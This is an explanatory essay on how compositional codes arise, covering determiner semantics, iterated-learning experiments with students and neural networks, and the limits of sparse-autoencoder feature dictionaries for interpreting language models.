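A new word shortens messages but lengthens the lexicon. Sometimes people can shorten the lexicon instead, by moving something that many entries repeat into the composition function. *Compositionality and the lexicon in evolutionary semantics* (Carcassi, 2026) illustrates this with the determiners "every", "some" and "no".

In "every zebra sleeps", let L be the set of zebras and R the set of things that sleep. L ∩ R is then the set of sleeping zebras, and |L| is the number of zebras. The usual definitions are:

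| Word | Usual entry | Entry with the restriction in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| every | \|L ∩ R\| = \|L\| | \|R\| = \|L\| |
| some | \|L ∩ R\| > 0 | \|R\| > 0 |
| no | \|L ∩ R\| = 0 | \|R\| = 0 |

All three of the usual entries restrict R to things that are also in L. In the alternative, the composition function does this once, for all determiners, by replacing R with L ∩ R before applying the determiner's own meaning. The entries are simpler, though the sentences mean the same and are no shorter.

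If the restriction takes s symbols and m entries repeat it, they use ms symbols in total. Stating it once in the rule takes s symbols, plus c more to say when it applies, so moving it there saves symbols when m > 1 + c/s. Unlike the saving from a new word, this saving depends on how many words share the restriction, not on how often people say them.

The restriction corresponds to a property called *conservativity*, which linguists believe all determiners have. "Every zebra sleeps" is true exactly when every zebra is a zebra that sleeps, so one only has to check the zebras. A made-up determiner "equi", meaning that two sets are the same size, would lack this property, because checking whether "equi zebras sleep" would require counting every sleeping animal in the park. "Only" also lacks it, since a sleeping lion makes "only zebras sleep" false, but Carcassi follows linguists who deny that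 "only" is a determiner.

To see whether efficiency could explain conservativity, Carcassi simulated speakers describing five objects to listeners. Both could see a number on each object, but only the speaker knew which objects were "targets". The simulated languages shared the same words for properties such as "even" and "prime", but differed in the meanings of their three determiners and in the rule for combining them with other words. Carcassi scored each language on the complexity of these meanings and this rule, and on how much a message narrowed down the possible targets.

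Fourteen of the sampled languages offered the best trade-offs between simplicity and informativeness, meaning no other sampled language was both simpler and more informative. The five simplest of these communicated poorly. The next six were slightly more complex but communicated far better, and all six were conservative, with the restriction stated in the rule. The last three were much more complex but only slightly more informative, and had determiners that also depended on the total number of objects.

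The restriction helped partly by making the definitions shorter, but it also mattered that listeners in the model inferred more than the speaker literally said. One of the six languages had words for "all", "none" and "at least two". When a speaker says that at least two even numbers are targets, the listener infers that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have used the stronger word. With listeners who took everything literally, the best languages were a mixture of conservative and non-conservative. When Carcassi didn't allow the rule to contain a restriction, the best languages were mostly non-conservative.

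This is a good demonstration that the rules and the lexicon have to be judged together, but it is weaker evidence about why real languages are conservative. The model has only three determiners and five objects, and it assumes compositionality. Complexity depends on the chosen primitives, but these don't obviously favour the result, since most of the sampled languages were not conservative. The model also doesn't simulate how languages change. To conclude that real languages should resemble the middle six, we have to assume that people wouldn't tolerate the poor communication of the simplest five or the complexity of the last three.

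If the account is right, it also affects how hard it is to teach new words. Carcassi cites experiments in which English speakers failed to learn a new non-conservative determiner, although they can learn verbs like "outnumber", which express a similarly complex idea. A rule that shortens some definitions could make other words very hard to add, because the definition of a word like "equi" depends on the information that the rule removes.

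There may be other limits on which phrases can become words. If some zebras are fast asleep, then some zebras are asleep, and if few are asleep, then few are fast asleep. "An even number of" allows neither inference, since two zebras could be fast asleep while three are asleep. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* discusses a proposal that no language has a simple determiner with this meaning. If so, the reason could be that people rarely need such a word or that it is hard to learn. Both explanations fit the break-even rule, so it can't be used to choose between them.

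### What a name gives besides brevity

Once the wardens have the word "rover", they can ask where rovers sleep, talk about rover tracks, and start a page in the logbook for what they learn. They could do all this with the phrase, but they would have to put the idea together again each time. tsvibt argues that names let people recall an idea when it is useful, combine it with others and gather knowledge around it, and compares this with programming. Early programs often jumped from one line to another, which made them hard to follow. When programmers gave a group of instructions a name, they could think about it as a unit.

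Names may also help people notice things. A botanist who knows the term "supervolute" will check whether one edge of a young leaf is curled inside the other, whereas most people just see a curled leaf. In *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists*, Sabien (2023) claims that people and especially cultures tend to lose distinctions that their language doesn't mark. He also argues that teaching a concept usually takes much less effort than discovering it. If three people each discover a concept and teach it to the other two, each ends up with three concepts for roughly the effort of discovering one and a half.

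These are arguments from examples, and the last figure is only a guess. A field may have a large vocabulary because its members discovered a lot, rather than the reverse. tsvibt accepts that doing experiments often matters more than having words, but replies that people need concepts to design and interpret experiments. The essay also warns against concluding that we have enough words because all our ideas seem to have one. Ideas without words are harder to remember, so we are less likely to think of them when we check.

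### What a name costs other people

Sabien thinks that useful words take almost no effort to learn, because they match distinctions people are already making, and that people soon forget useless ones. A reader of *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists* replied that this considers only whether one person should adopt a word. When a whole community uses the word, anyone who doesn't learn it will have trouble following the conversation, and newcomers may decide that the community isn't for them.

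For a speaker, a listener who has never heard a word is like one who has forgotten it. If more than one in eight of the people a warden talks to have never heard "rover" and won't come across it again, he does better to use the six-word phrase with everyone. If he can tell who knows the word, he can use it only with them.

A name can also make people think they understand something when they don't. The AI alignment researcher Nate Soares, whom Sabien quotes, generally approves of jargon but suspects that people pick up a way of talking without the way of thinking behind it. Words built from familiar parts can make this worse. "Vitamin" comes from "vital" and "amine", but as tsvibt notes, most vitamins have no amine group. A word without familiar parts takes longer to teach, but listeners can tell that they need an explanation.

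The break-even rule assumes that the phrase needs no teaching, but Strohl's eight-word summary of naturalism, though accurate, misleads people who lack the concept. If the phrase needs the same 14,000-word explanation as the name, the name saves words from the first use.

Even a word that someone understands well can make it harder for them to think about a subject in other ways. One commenter on Sabien's essay found it much harder to observe a subject afresh after learning somebody else's term for part of it. Another had read a post dividing curiosity into "open" and "active", disliked the division, and couldn't think about curiosity without it for about a month, until they forgot it.

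A warden can say "rover" to his colleagues and "young male zebra without a herd" to a visitor, since each suits the listener. If the visitor stays for the season, the warden can use the phrase to teach her the word, and she can then use it in sentences that the full phrase would have made too clumsy.

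## Experiments on how compositional codes arise

The warden and the visitor he teaches the word "rover" both speak English, so they already have a way of combining words. Researchers have studied people and neural networks that start with arbitrary signals and could settle on almost any code. Many of them develop codes with reusable parts, especially when newcomers have to learn the code and its users also have to tell different ideas apart.

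Much of this research uses *iterated learning*, in which each person learns something by observing someone who learned it the same way. An experimenter teaches a made-up language to one participant, then teaches the next participant whatever the first produced, and so on down a chain. Participants' mistakes change the language, and the changes that last are mostly the ones that later participants find easy to learn.

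### Two pressures, and what each does alone

A learner sees 14 of 27 pictures with their names and then has to name all 27. Each picture shows a square, circle or triangle that is black, blue or red and that moves sideways, bounces or spirals.

The easiest code to learn uses one word for every picture. Anyone can pick it up from a single picture, but a listener learns nothing from it. Researchers call such codes *degenerate*. If the code only has to distinguish the pictures, 27 unrelated words work as well as any other code. Each word then conveys log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, but a learner who has seen 14 pictures can't work out the names of the other 13.

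A code with one part for each colour, shape and movement also conveys 4.75 bits, but has only nine parts to learn. If the 14 pictures are chosen at random, the chance that the learner will see every part at least once is more than 99.8%. Researchers call the limited sample a *learning bottleneck*. In *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014) say that holistic languages become compositional when learners repeatedly pass them through this bottleneck.

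Chain experiments test whether learners who receive a holistic code will turn it into a compositional one, even if none of them intends to. Plotkin and Nowak's model left this question out.

### Passing a language down a chain of students

Early evidence came from computer simulations. The linguist Derek Bickerton compared this work to looking for car keys where the street lamps are, because it left out many realistic conditions. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* adds that people may not have the learning biases that programmers build into their models.

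Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, therefore ran the process with 80 university students, using the 27 pictures described above. There were two experiments, each with four chains of ten people. Every chain began with random strings of syllables as names. Each student saw 14 pictures with their names six times and then typed a name for each of the 27, and the researchers used those answers to teach the next student. The students thought their task was to copy an alien language as well as they could, and many didn't notice that the test included new pictures.

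In the first experiment, the languages became much easier to pass on. The average error fell by about 0.75 on a scale from 0 (the student reproduced every name exactly) to 1 (the names were as different as possible). Some of the later students gave all 27 pictures exactly the same names as the student before them, although they had seen only 14.

They managed this because the languages had lost most of their words. The four chains started with 27 words each and ended with two, four, five and four. In one final language, "tuge" meant anything that moved sideways, "poi" meant anything that spiralled, and bouncing squares, circles and triangles each had their own word. If all the pictures are equally likely, this language conveys about 2.1 bits per word, less than half the original 4.75. All four chains lost the distinctions between colours, and one student concluded that colour wasn't important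 to the aliens.

In the second experiment, Kirby and colleagues added a filter. Whenever a student had used one word for several pictures, the researchers kept only one of those pictures, chosen at random, in the next student's training. Students didn't know about the filter, but because of it they never saw a word paired with more than one picture in training. In one chain, the student in the ninth generation had a different word for every picture. The words began with *n*, *l* or *r* depending on the colour and, with one exception, ended in *-ki*, *-plo* or *-pilu* depending on the movement. The middle of the word indicated the shape, but less regularly. For example, *-aho-* stood for one shape in "lahoplo" and another in "rahoplo".

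This was the best case, as no other student in the second experiment produced 27 different words, and the other three chains ended with 12, 12 and 16. Structure increased on average, but with just four chains, the increase is significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test.

All of these students already spoke a compositional language, so they might have copied its design. Kirby and colleagues reply that copying can't be the whole explanation, because similar students doing the same task produced ambiguous words in one experiment and words built from parts in the other. The filter clearly mattered, but people who had never used a compositional language might not have responded to it by building words from parts.

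Experiments with less experienced language users partly test this. Raviv and Arnon (2018), in *Systematicity but not compositionality*, compared children with adults. Both groups developed consistent patterns of ambiguity when a word could have several meanings, but only the adults created compositional structure when each word could have only one. This fits the idea that long experience with language helps, but Raviv and Arnon attribute the difference to the children's poorer learning overall.

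Some structure can arise without help from language. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) asked people to recall meaningless sequences that they didn't use to communicate. As the sequences passed along a chain of participants, they developed statistical patterns like those of language, which is built from reusable elements. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* describes a similar effect in chains of baboons. These results suggest that limited memory is enough to produce reusable chunks, but they don't explain how the chunks get meanings, which a compositional code also requires.

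### Scoring a code for structure

Researchers usually measure the structure of these languages by *topographic similarity*. They take every pair of ideas and work out how different the two ideas are and how different their messages are. The score is the correlation between the two:

topographic similarity = corr(d(ideaᵢ, ideaⱼ), d(messageᵢ, messageⱼ)), over all pairs i < j.

It is high when similar ideas have similar messages. For example, suppose there are four objects, one for each combination of red or blue and round or square. The distance between two objects is the number of properties in which they differ, so four of the six pairs have a distance of one and the other two have a distance of two. The distance between two messages is the number of letters that differ. Four possible codes score as follows.

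| Code | Red round | Red square | Blue round | Blue square | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | aa | ab | ba | bb | 1 |
| Compositional, with longer shape words | accc | addd | bccc | bddd | 0.76 |
| Colour only | aa | aa | bb | bb | 0.5 |
| Holistic | aa | ab | bb | ba | −0.5 |

The 8 compositional codes counted earlier for these objects all score 1, and the 16 holistic ones all score −0.5. So assigning the four messages at random gives a one-in-three chance of a perfect score. A perfect score by chance is much less likely with 27 pictures, but Kirby and colleagues still compared each language with 1,000 random reassignments of its own words.

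The table also shows some problems with the score. The code with longer shape words is perfectly regular, but it scores only 0.76 because a change of shape alters three letters and a change of colour alters one. The code that ignores shape scores 0.5, far above the holistic code, even though it can't distinguish a red circle from a red square. The holistic code also has more order than its score suggests. Its first letter always gives the colour, and its second letter is *a* for red round objects and blue square ones, which is a rule someone could learn and use.

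A code with a high score may therefore not be compositional, and one with a low score may still follow a rule that users could extend to new ideas. Elmoznino and colleagues' measure, which depends on how simple the semantics is, avoids some of these problems but is much harder to calculate.

### New learners or new partners

The filter in the second experiment was artificial. In real life, people avoid ambiguous words because they want others to understand them. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015), Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues replaced the filter with communication. In one condition, two people learned a language and used it to talk to each other about a set of items, and the researchers then taught their version of the language to a new pair. In the other, the same two people kept talking for several rounds.

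The chains of new pairs developed words with reusable parts, while the fixed pairs developed holistic codes with a separate label for each item. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues concluded that a compositional code requires both pressure from learning, which favours simplicity, and pressure from communication, which favours distinct messages. Later experiments with other sets of items and with made-up sign languages gave the same result.

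This makes sense if the total effort includes learning the lexicon as well as using it. A fixed pair learns its lexicon once, so after enough rounds the effort of learning it hardly matters. In a chain, every new pair has to learn the lexicon again, so a code with fewer parts keeps saving effort.

But new learners may not be necessary. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, point out that each person in the fixed pairs had only one partner and a small, unchanging set of items, and had plenty of time to memorise a label for each item. In an earlier experiment by Selten and Warglien (2007), 12% of pairs developed compositional codes without new learners. Raviv and colleagues expected this to happen much more often if people had several partners and a growing number of things to talk about.

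Six groups of four Dutch speakers took part, and each group kept the same members throughout. Each scene showed one of four unfamiliar shapes moving in some direction, and each had its own fill pattern. The group began by making up names for eight scenes, and new scenes were added over the following rounds until there were 23. In each round, the group split into two pairs, and members changed partners between rounds. One person typed a description, and the other had to pick the right scene out of eight.

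The languages became more structured fairly steadily, and the correlation between meanings and words reached about 0.6 in some groups. New names also stabilized faster as the game went on. Names introduced in the second round had an average similarity of 0.35 from one round to the next, compared with 0.49 for names introduced in the sixth. By then, speakers could presumably build a name for a new scene from parts the group already used.

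Still, the languages were not very efficient. Raviv and colleagues' statistical model estimates that listeners chose correctly about 30% of the time in the first round and just under 60% in the seventh, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Even at the end, two members' names for the same scene shared only about half their letters.

Raviv and colleagues also combined these results with data from 18 more groups, some with eight members, for a total of 144 people. After allowing for the number of rounds, the structure score rose by about 0.04 for each additional partner, and the number of scenes made no further difference. They conclude that having several partners was the main cause. This is plausible, because someone who talks to seven people may have to remember seven labels for each scene unless the labels follow a pattern. But participants met new partners and new scenes in the same early rounds,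 so the analysis can't separate the two effects as well as an experiment that varied each separately.

If remembering other people's labels is the problem, larger groups should develop more structured languages, and they did in a further experiment by Raviv and colleagues. Languages with more speakers also tend to be more regular, although they differ from languages with fewer speakers in many other ways. Some other experiments and simulations have found no effect of group size, so this effect is less well established than that of new learners.

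### Networks that invent their own codes

With neural networks, researchers can test much larger sets of ideas on learners that have never used human language. In a typical experiment on *emergent communication*, a sender network receives a picture or a list of properties and produces a string of symbols. A receiver network must then pick out the right object or reconstruct it. The symbols mean nothing at first, and training reinforces whatever leads to success. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, reviewed 181 publications and found their results hard to compare because researchers use so many different measures.

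In several experiments described by Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022) in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, networks learned compositional languages more easily than others, as people do. When researchers kept resetting some of the networks so that they had to learn the language again, the language became more compositional, much as it did in the chains of students. *Modelling the Emergence of Positional Compositional Structure* reports that a consistent word order also developed in simulated chains of networks, and that the researchers had to devise a new score to detect it.

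Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) trained networks to communicate about objects with two properties, each with 100 possible values, using strings of three symbols from an alphabet of 100. That gives 10,000 objects and a million possible messages. Unexpectedly, networks could communicate successfully about combinations that had not occurred in training even when their messages didn't score as compositional. An earlier experiment had suggested the same.

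The networks might have found a general rule that doesn't give each property its own symbols. English with the letter-counting rule is similar, since it extends to new sentences without being compositional. Or the networks' codes might have had meaningful parts that the scores missed, for example because the networks used synonyms or varied the order of the symbols.

Auersperger and Pecina (2022) later defended the link with compositionality in *Defending compositionality in emergent languages*, as did Conklin and Smith (2023), who argued that compositionality emerges reliably in networks if one allows for variation. Neither reply entirely removes the original difficulty. A measure that allows for every kind of variation will count almost any code as compositional, as Partee's principle does.

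Galke and colleagues think the networks behave differently from people because they have too much memory. A large network can memorise a separate message for every object, and even a different version for every partner, so it has little need to compose messages from parts. They propose giving it too little capacity to do this. Two earlier studies showed that learning the structure takes less capacity than memorising the examples, which supports part of the proposal. They also point out that in most simulations one network always sends and another always receives, whereas people who can understand a message can usually also produce it.

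Their explanation would also account for the results on group size. Chaabouni and colleagues (2022) tested groups of up to 100 networks and found no consistent advantage for larger ones. Rita and colleagues (2022) found that size alone made no difference, but that larger groups developed more structure when their members learned at different speeds. Agreeing on a pattern may be much less necessary for a group of identical networks with ample memory than for eight people with limited memory.

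Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, tried to build the pressures into training. A sender describes an image in a string of symbols, and a receiver tries to redraw the image from that string. The researchers changed the usual method in three ways.

The receiver has to redraw the image after every symbol, without waiting for the end of the message. If x is the image, C is the number of symbols, and x̂ᵢ is the receiver's attempt after the first i of them, training minimises the average of

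(1/C) × [λ · error(x, x̂₁) + λ² · error(x, x̂₂) + … + λᶜ · error(x, x̂_C)].

This rewards senders for putting useful information early. The number λ determines how much more the later attempts count. A value of 1.5 worked best, which makes the tenth attempt count about 38 times as much as the first.

Each new sender also learns from the previous one, but it can use any symbols as long as the old receiver draws the same image from them. Elberg and colleagues expected this looser imitation to give new senders more freedom to find simpler codes. The third change trains the new sender to make its messages for different images as different as possible, which serves a similar purpose to the filter in the student chains.

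The three changes together raised topographic similarity from 0.244 to 0.292 on a set of 480,000 images of simple objects that varied in six properties. They also reduced the number of symbols the receiver needed for a good picture from ten to seven. On about a million images of a robot arm, topographic similarity rose from 0.133 to 0.153, but the error in the final picture also rose, from 0.015 to 0.020. The gains in structure were small but consistent over ten runs, so the pressures do seem to have an effect.

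Networks can still benefit from structure that they wouldn't have developed on their own. In a study first released as *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023), Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) found that both people and deep networks learn artificial languages better when the languages have more compositional structure. This is compatible with Chaabouni and colleagues' result, because two networks that develop their own code may succeed with one that other learners would find difficult.

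### Who decides what the parts are?

In most of these experiments, the researchers have already divided the world into parts. The pictures in the student chains came from a grid of three shapes, three colours and three movements, with one picture for each combination. The argument from limited learning depends on ideas sharing parts, which a grid like this guarantees. The grid also makes every combination equally common, so no idea comes up often enough to be worth a separate sign. De Ponte's computer model is more realistic in this respect, because some of its situations are more frequent than others.

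The disappearance of colour words shows that participants don't always accept the parts they are offered. Raviv and colleagues gave their participants more freedom, because the shapes could move in any of 16 directions and each scene had its own pattern. A group could have created a holistic code by naming every scene after its pattern. Most of the structure that developed instead described shape and direction, but groups divided the directions differently. One used seven directions, each with its own one-letter ending. Another combined up or down with left or right, so that a particular shape moving up and to the right was "hakima-hi-mwahp". These groups at least partly chose their own primitives. Carr and colleagues (2017) went further by using an open-ended, continuous range of meanings to see whether categories and compositional structure could develop together.

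New sign languages provide evidence from people who did not already share a language, expressing meanings that no experimenter had chosen. Raviv and colleagues cite research on Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf people in Nicaragua have developed in recent decades. Everyone in the first group of signers could combine signs into sentences. More than a fifth of them also used separate signs for how something moved and where it went, such as rolling and downwards, although one gesture could have shown both. Later groups of learners made the language more regular and introduced finer distinctions within words.

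## Lists of features and composed representations in language models

An observer could see that some Nicaraguan signers used separate signs for rolling and downwards when one gesture would have been enough. A researcher looking inside a language model sees only activations, which are lists of numbers that may be thousands long, and has to work out what their parts are, if they have any. The best-known tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary.

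### From activations to a dictionary

Suppose an activation x is a list of d numbers. The dictionary has N entries, v₁ to v_N, where N is much larger than d. Each entry is also a list of d numbers, or in other words a direction in the space of activations. In the usual design, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, an encoder first works out how strongly each entry is active:

h = ReLU(W(x − b) + c).

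Here W is a table of learned numbers, b and c are learned lists, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which switches most entries off. A decoder then adds up the active entries in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = b + h₁v₁ + … + h_N v_N.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + … + h_N).

The first term is the error in the copy. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which favours descriptions with few active entries, and λ sets its weight. Researchers normally keep every v at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the entries longer and the strengths smaller. Potts points out in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) that without the penalty, a dictionary this large could copy activations almost perfectly without explaining anything.

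Researchers don't specify in advance which properties the autoencoder should find. They label each entry afterward by reading the text that activates it most strongly. In a well-known case, the AI company Anthropic found entries related to the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude. When researchers amplified them, Claude mentioned the bridge or something related to it in every answer. So researchers can use dictionary entries both to identify topics in text and to change what the model does.

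Sparse autoencoders are based on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that an activation is a weighted sum of directions that stand for features. A model can represent more features than the activation has numbers, which researchers call *superposition*. This works if the directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few features are active at once, because the features then interfere little with each other. If the hypothesis were true of everything in a model, a large enough dictionary of features might describe the model completely. Some researchers hoped to make a model safe by checking every feature in such a dictionary.

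Existing dictionaries were far from this. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq examined how well models predict text when a dictionary's copies replace their real activations. The best result he knew of came from an OpenAI dictionary for GPT-4 with 16 million entries, which left GPT-4 predicting text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Papers often report that a dictionary recovers over 90% of performance, but they usually compare it with wiping out the activations. If wiping them out raises the model's prediction error from 2 to 13, a dictionary that raises it to 3 has recovered 91%, even though an increase from 2 to 3 is a serious loss.

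### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024, Lewis Smith, who was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, argued that the idea that a network's features can be listed completely, which he called the *strong feature hypothesis*, was probably false. He accepted that networks represent some features as directions, since researchers had found many convincing cases. But the hypothesis also requires networks to represent everything this way, and each direction to stand for something people can understand on its own.

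It isn't clear what would count as a single simple concept. There could be one entry for dogs, one for each breed, or both. A bigger dictionary doesn't settle this, because a large enough one could have an entry for every piece of training data. Smith compared this to Borges's story about Funes, a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and can't see why this is the opposite of a number system.

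Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter's purpose would be hard to work out from the program's inputs and outputs alone. Researchers who label entries by looking at text could easily miss something similar in a language model.

Smith's most far-reaching objection, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can behave as if it had a rule or a goal without representing it anywhere. If the chess program AlphaZero prefers a move after searching 200 moves ahead, the program must record the choice somewhere, but the reasons may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model. But if a model's harmful tendencies resulted from many small habits together, a list of features could omit those tendencies. Smith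 agreed that researchers could still use a dictionary of features to find examples of worrying behaviour, but finding none wouldn't show that the model was safe.

In a later review of his essay, Smith thought he should have been more confident and simply called the hypothesis wrong. His main objection was now that it leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still need to explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a good objection to the idea that an active feature is all there is to understanding. It doesn't apply to the weaker claim that later parts of the network use the feature in a certain way. That claim is close to Smith's own view that a feature gets its meaning from its use in the network. He also thought that far fewer people now believed the hypothesis, and that people still found sparse autoencoders useful for exploring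 and debugging models.

### Six parts or nine combinations

In one of Smith's examples, a model represents circles, triangles and squares that are each red, blue or green. The model has six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. But an autoencoder with a large enough dictionary may end up with nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the directions for red and triangle are perpendicular and have length 1. With separate entries for red and triangle, a red triangle activates both at strength 1, so the strengths add up to 2. With a single entry for the combination, it activates only that entry. The entry's direction must also have length 1, so it needs a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41 to reproduce the activation. Both descriptions reproduce the activation exactly, but the combination gets the lower penalty.

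If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, though, picking one out takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits with either dictionary, just as the wardens' messages were equally long in both codes. Six entries take less space than nine, so the dictionary of parts gives the shorter two-part code.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, uses a similar example but claims that the combinations also have a shorter description. This is true for some ways of counting. A code based only on the fact that two of the six entries are active has to distinguish 15 possible pairs, which takes 3.91 bits. But six of those pairs, such as red with blue, are impossible, and a code that excludes them needs only 3.17 bits. The penalty doesn't reward the autoencoder for this kind of structure.

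The difference becomes enormous with more attributes. Suppose that objects have ten attributes, such as colour, shape and size, with ten possible values each. There are 100 parts and 10¹⁰ combinations. A dictionary could also have entries for groups of attributes, such as every pairing of a colour with a shape:

| Attributes in each entry | Entries | Active at once | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
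| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 500 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 1 | 3.2 |

If all combinations are equally common, each description takes the same 33.2 bits. The penalty always favours the next row, so the size of the dictionary determines how far down the table the autoencoder can go. Anthropic trained a dictionary with 34 million entries, which is far too few for the last row but would be ample for the third if the model represented nothing else.

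One reply to these arguments is that a real model has many other things to represent. Text may involve animals, Latin grammar or computer code, but rarely all three at once. A dictionary that used a thousand entries for particular animals would have fewer left for other subjects. So an autoencoder trained on all kinds of text may do better by learning parts for any one subject, even if it would learn combinations when trained on that subject alone.

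The essay from Apollo Research doesn't claim that autoencoders always learn combinations, and a follow-up comment describes a case where the parts need fewer active entries. The example has two groups of nine parts, with three active in each group. A dictionary of parts activates six entries, while a dictionary with an entry for each of the 81 pairs, one part from each group, activates nine. This favors the parts if the training method limits how many entries can be active, as some newer methods do. But if the method penalizes total strength and the parts are perpendicular, the combinations still have a lower penalty. Each of the nine active pairs needs a strength of only √2/3, for a total of about 4.2, compared with 6 for the parts.

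Some evidence suggests that real dictionaries contain entries like these. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, note that an earlier study of a small language model found separate entries for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related problem called *absorption*. An entry for numbers may stop responding to dates and percentages once these have their own entries. Someone using the numbers entry to find numbers would then miss some, although its label would still seem right.

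### Composition and superposition compete for space

The colour-and-shape example comes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who used it in 1989 to compare ways neurons might represent objects. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses it to distinguish two ideas that people often confuse. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off. Representing each combination of colour and shape with its own neuron takes 16 neurons. Using one neuron for each colour and one for each shape takes eight. If any pattern of neurons can represent a combination, four neurons are enough, because they have 2⁴ = 16 patterns.

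With eight neurons, the network composes objects from parts. With four, it uses superposition, and its code is holistic, since no single neuron stands for anything. Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. Suppose m neurons have 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can't be larger than m. If only one feature is active at a time, m neurons can represent up to 2ᵐ features.

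Networks can still do some of both because, in practice, few features are active at once and many combinations never occur, which leaves patterns free for other features. Olah thinks that composition makes networks much easier to understand, because people can study the features one by one instead of every combination. That is a good reason to look for such features, but it isn't evidence that networks use them.

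### Which colour goes with which shape?

Features for parts, unlike features for combinations, don't specify which parts belong together. If a model represents a red square and a blue circle by adding the directions for their features, it gets red + square + blue + circle. A blue square and a red circle give exactly the same sum, so no dictionary could distinguish the two scenes. A model that can identify which shape is red must represent more than this sum. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this problem of matching features to objects the *binding problem*.

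Olah points out that a code with a separate neuron for each coloured shape doesn't have this problem. It can activate the neurons for "red circle" and "blue square" together. For directions to work the same way, the direction for "red square" can't be just the sum of the directions for "red" and "square". The network would then need a new direction for every combination.

Wattenberg and Viégas survey other solutions. Their example is a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same features as a capybara perched on a duck. Let x stand for the animal on top and y for the one below. A network could transform each with its own matrix before adding them:

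r = Ax + By.

For example, suppose the duck is (1, 0) and the capybara is (0, 1). The matrix A leaves a list unchanged, and B swaps its two numbers. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0), while a capybara on a duck is (0, 2). Without the matrices, both would be (1, 1). In a space with many dimensions, A and B can move the features to nearly perpendicular directions, so later layers can read the two animals separately. But this doubles the number of directions in use, which increases interference.

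With more matrices, a network could represent more slots, or whole trees. If a phrase has two parts, c₁ and c₂, the network could represent it as M₁c₁ + M₂c₂. It could then treat this result as one part of a longer phrase and apply the matrices again. The order of the matrices generally matters, so the same word contributes differently at different places in the tree. Wattenberg and Viégas think transformers, the networks behind most language models, could easily use slots like these. Transformers' attention layers copy information from one word's activation to another's in a similar but not identical way.

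A model can also use the separate activation it has for each word. The activation for "red" might contain a pointer to the position of "square" in the sentence. Or "red" and "square" might share one tag, while "blue" and "circle" share another. Wattenberg and Viégas describe evidence that some language models use pointers and tags. Researchers found that in BERT, an earlier language model, the distances between words' activations reflected how far apart the words were in the sentence's grammatical tree.

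Another family of methods multiplies the two lists. If x and y each have n numbers, the table xyᵀ contains every product of a number from x and one from y. The table depends on the order of x and y, and anyone who knows y can recover x, because xyᵀy is x times a number. But the table has n² numbers, which the network would have to compress back into n. A related method uses lists of zeros and ones and shuffles one list before combining it with the other. The evidence that networks use multiplication is mixed. One study of an image model found mostly negative results, while another study found signs of multiplication in an older kind of language network.

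These mechanisms could make a dictionary misleading in different ways. If a network uses x + Ay, the dictionary may contain two entries for "duck", one for each position. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo" features. A network with a feature for toxic text might have one direction for the current word and another for the previous word. A test based on the second direction could detect toxic text quite well, but removing that direction might barely change the network's answers, because the network relies more on the first.

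The dictionary may also miss things completely. Tags could be different in every sentence, as long as words that belong together have matching tags. No particular direction would then mean anything, and an autoencoder would have nothing to find. Multiplication could also create up to m² combined features from m simple ones, many of them too rare for an autoencoder to learn. For instance, "inspiring architecture" might be too rare even if "inspiring" and "architecture" are each common enough. Wattenberg and Viégas present most of these consequences as conjectures about idealised networks and call for experiments to test them.

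### When two dictionaries fit the same activations

Bushnaq gives a hypothetical example in which every feature is a direction but no single dictionary describes the model well. A language model has features for 1,000 animals, all lying in a space of only 50 dimensions, which are attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. The direction for "elephant" is a particular setting of the 50 attributes.

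Some parts of the model use the animal directions to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attributes, for example to work out that a furry animal could trigger someone's allergy. A researcher can describe the activation as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes. With animals, the part that stores facts about elephants looks simple, but the part that deals with allergies seems to depend on hundreds of animals. With attributes, the allergy part looks simple, but the part that stores facts about elephants seems to depend on many attributes. Including both sums doesn't help, because together they give twice the activation. Halving every strength fixes the total, but it gives each feature the wrong value and makes each part of the model seem to depend on both lists.

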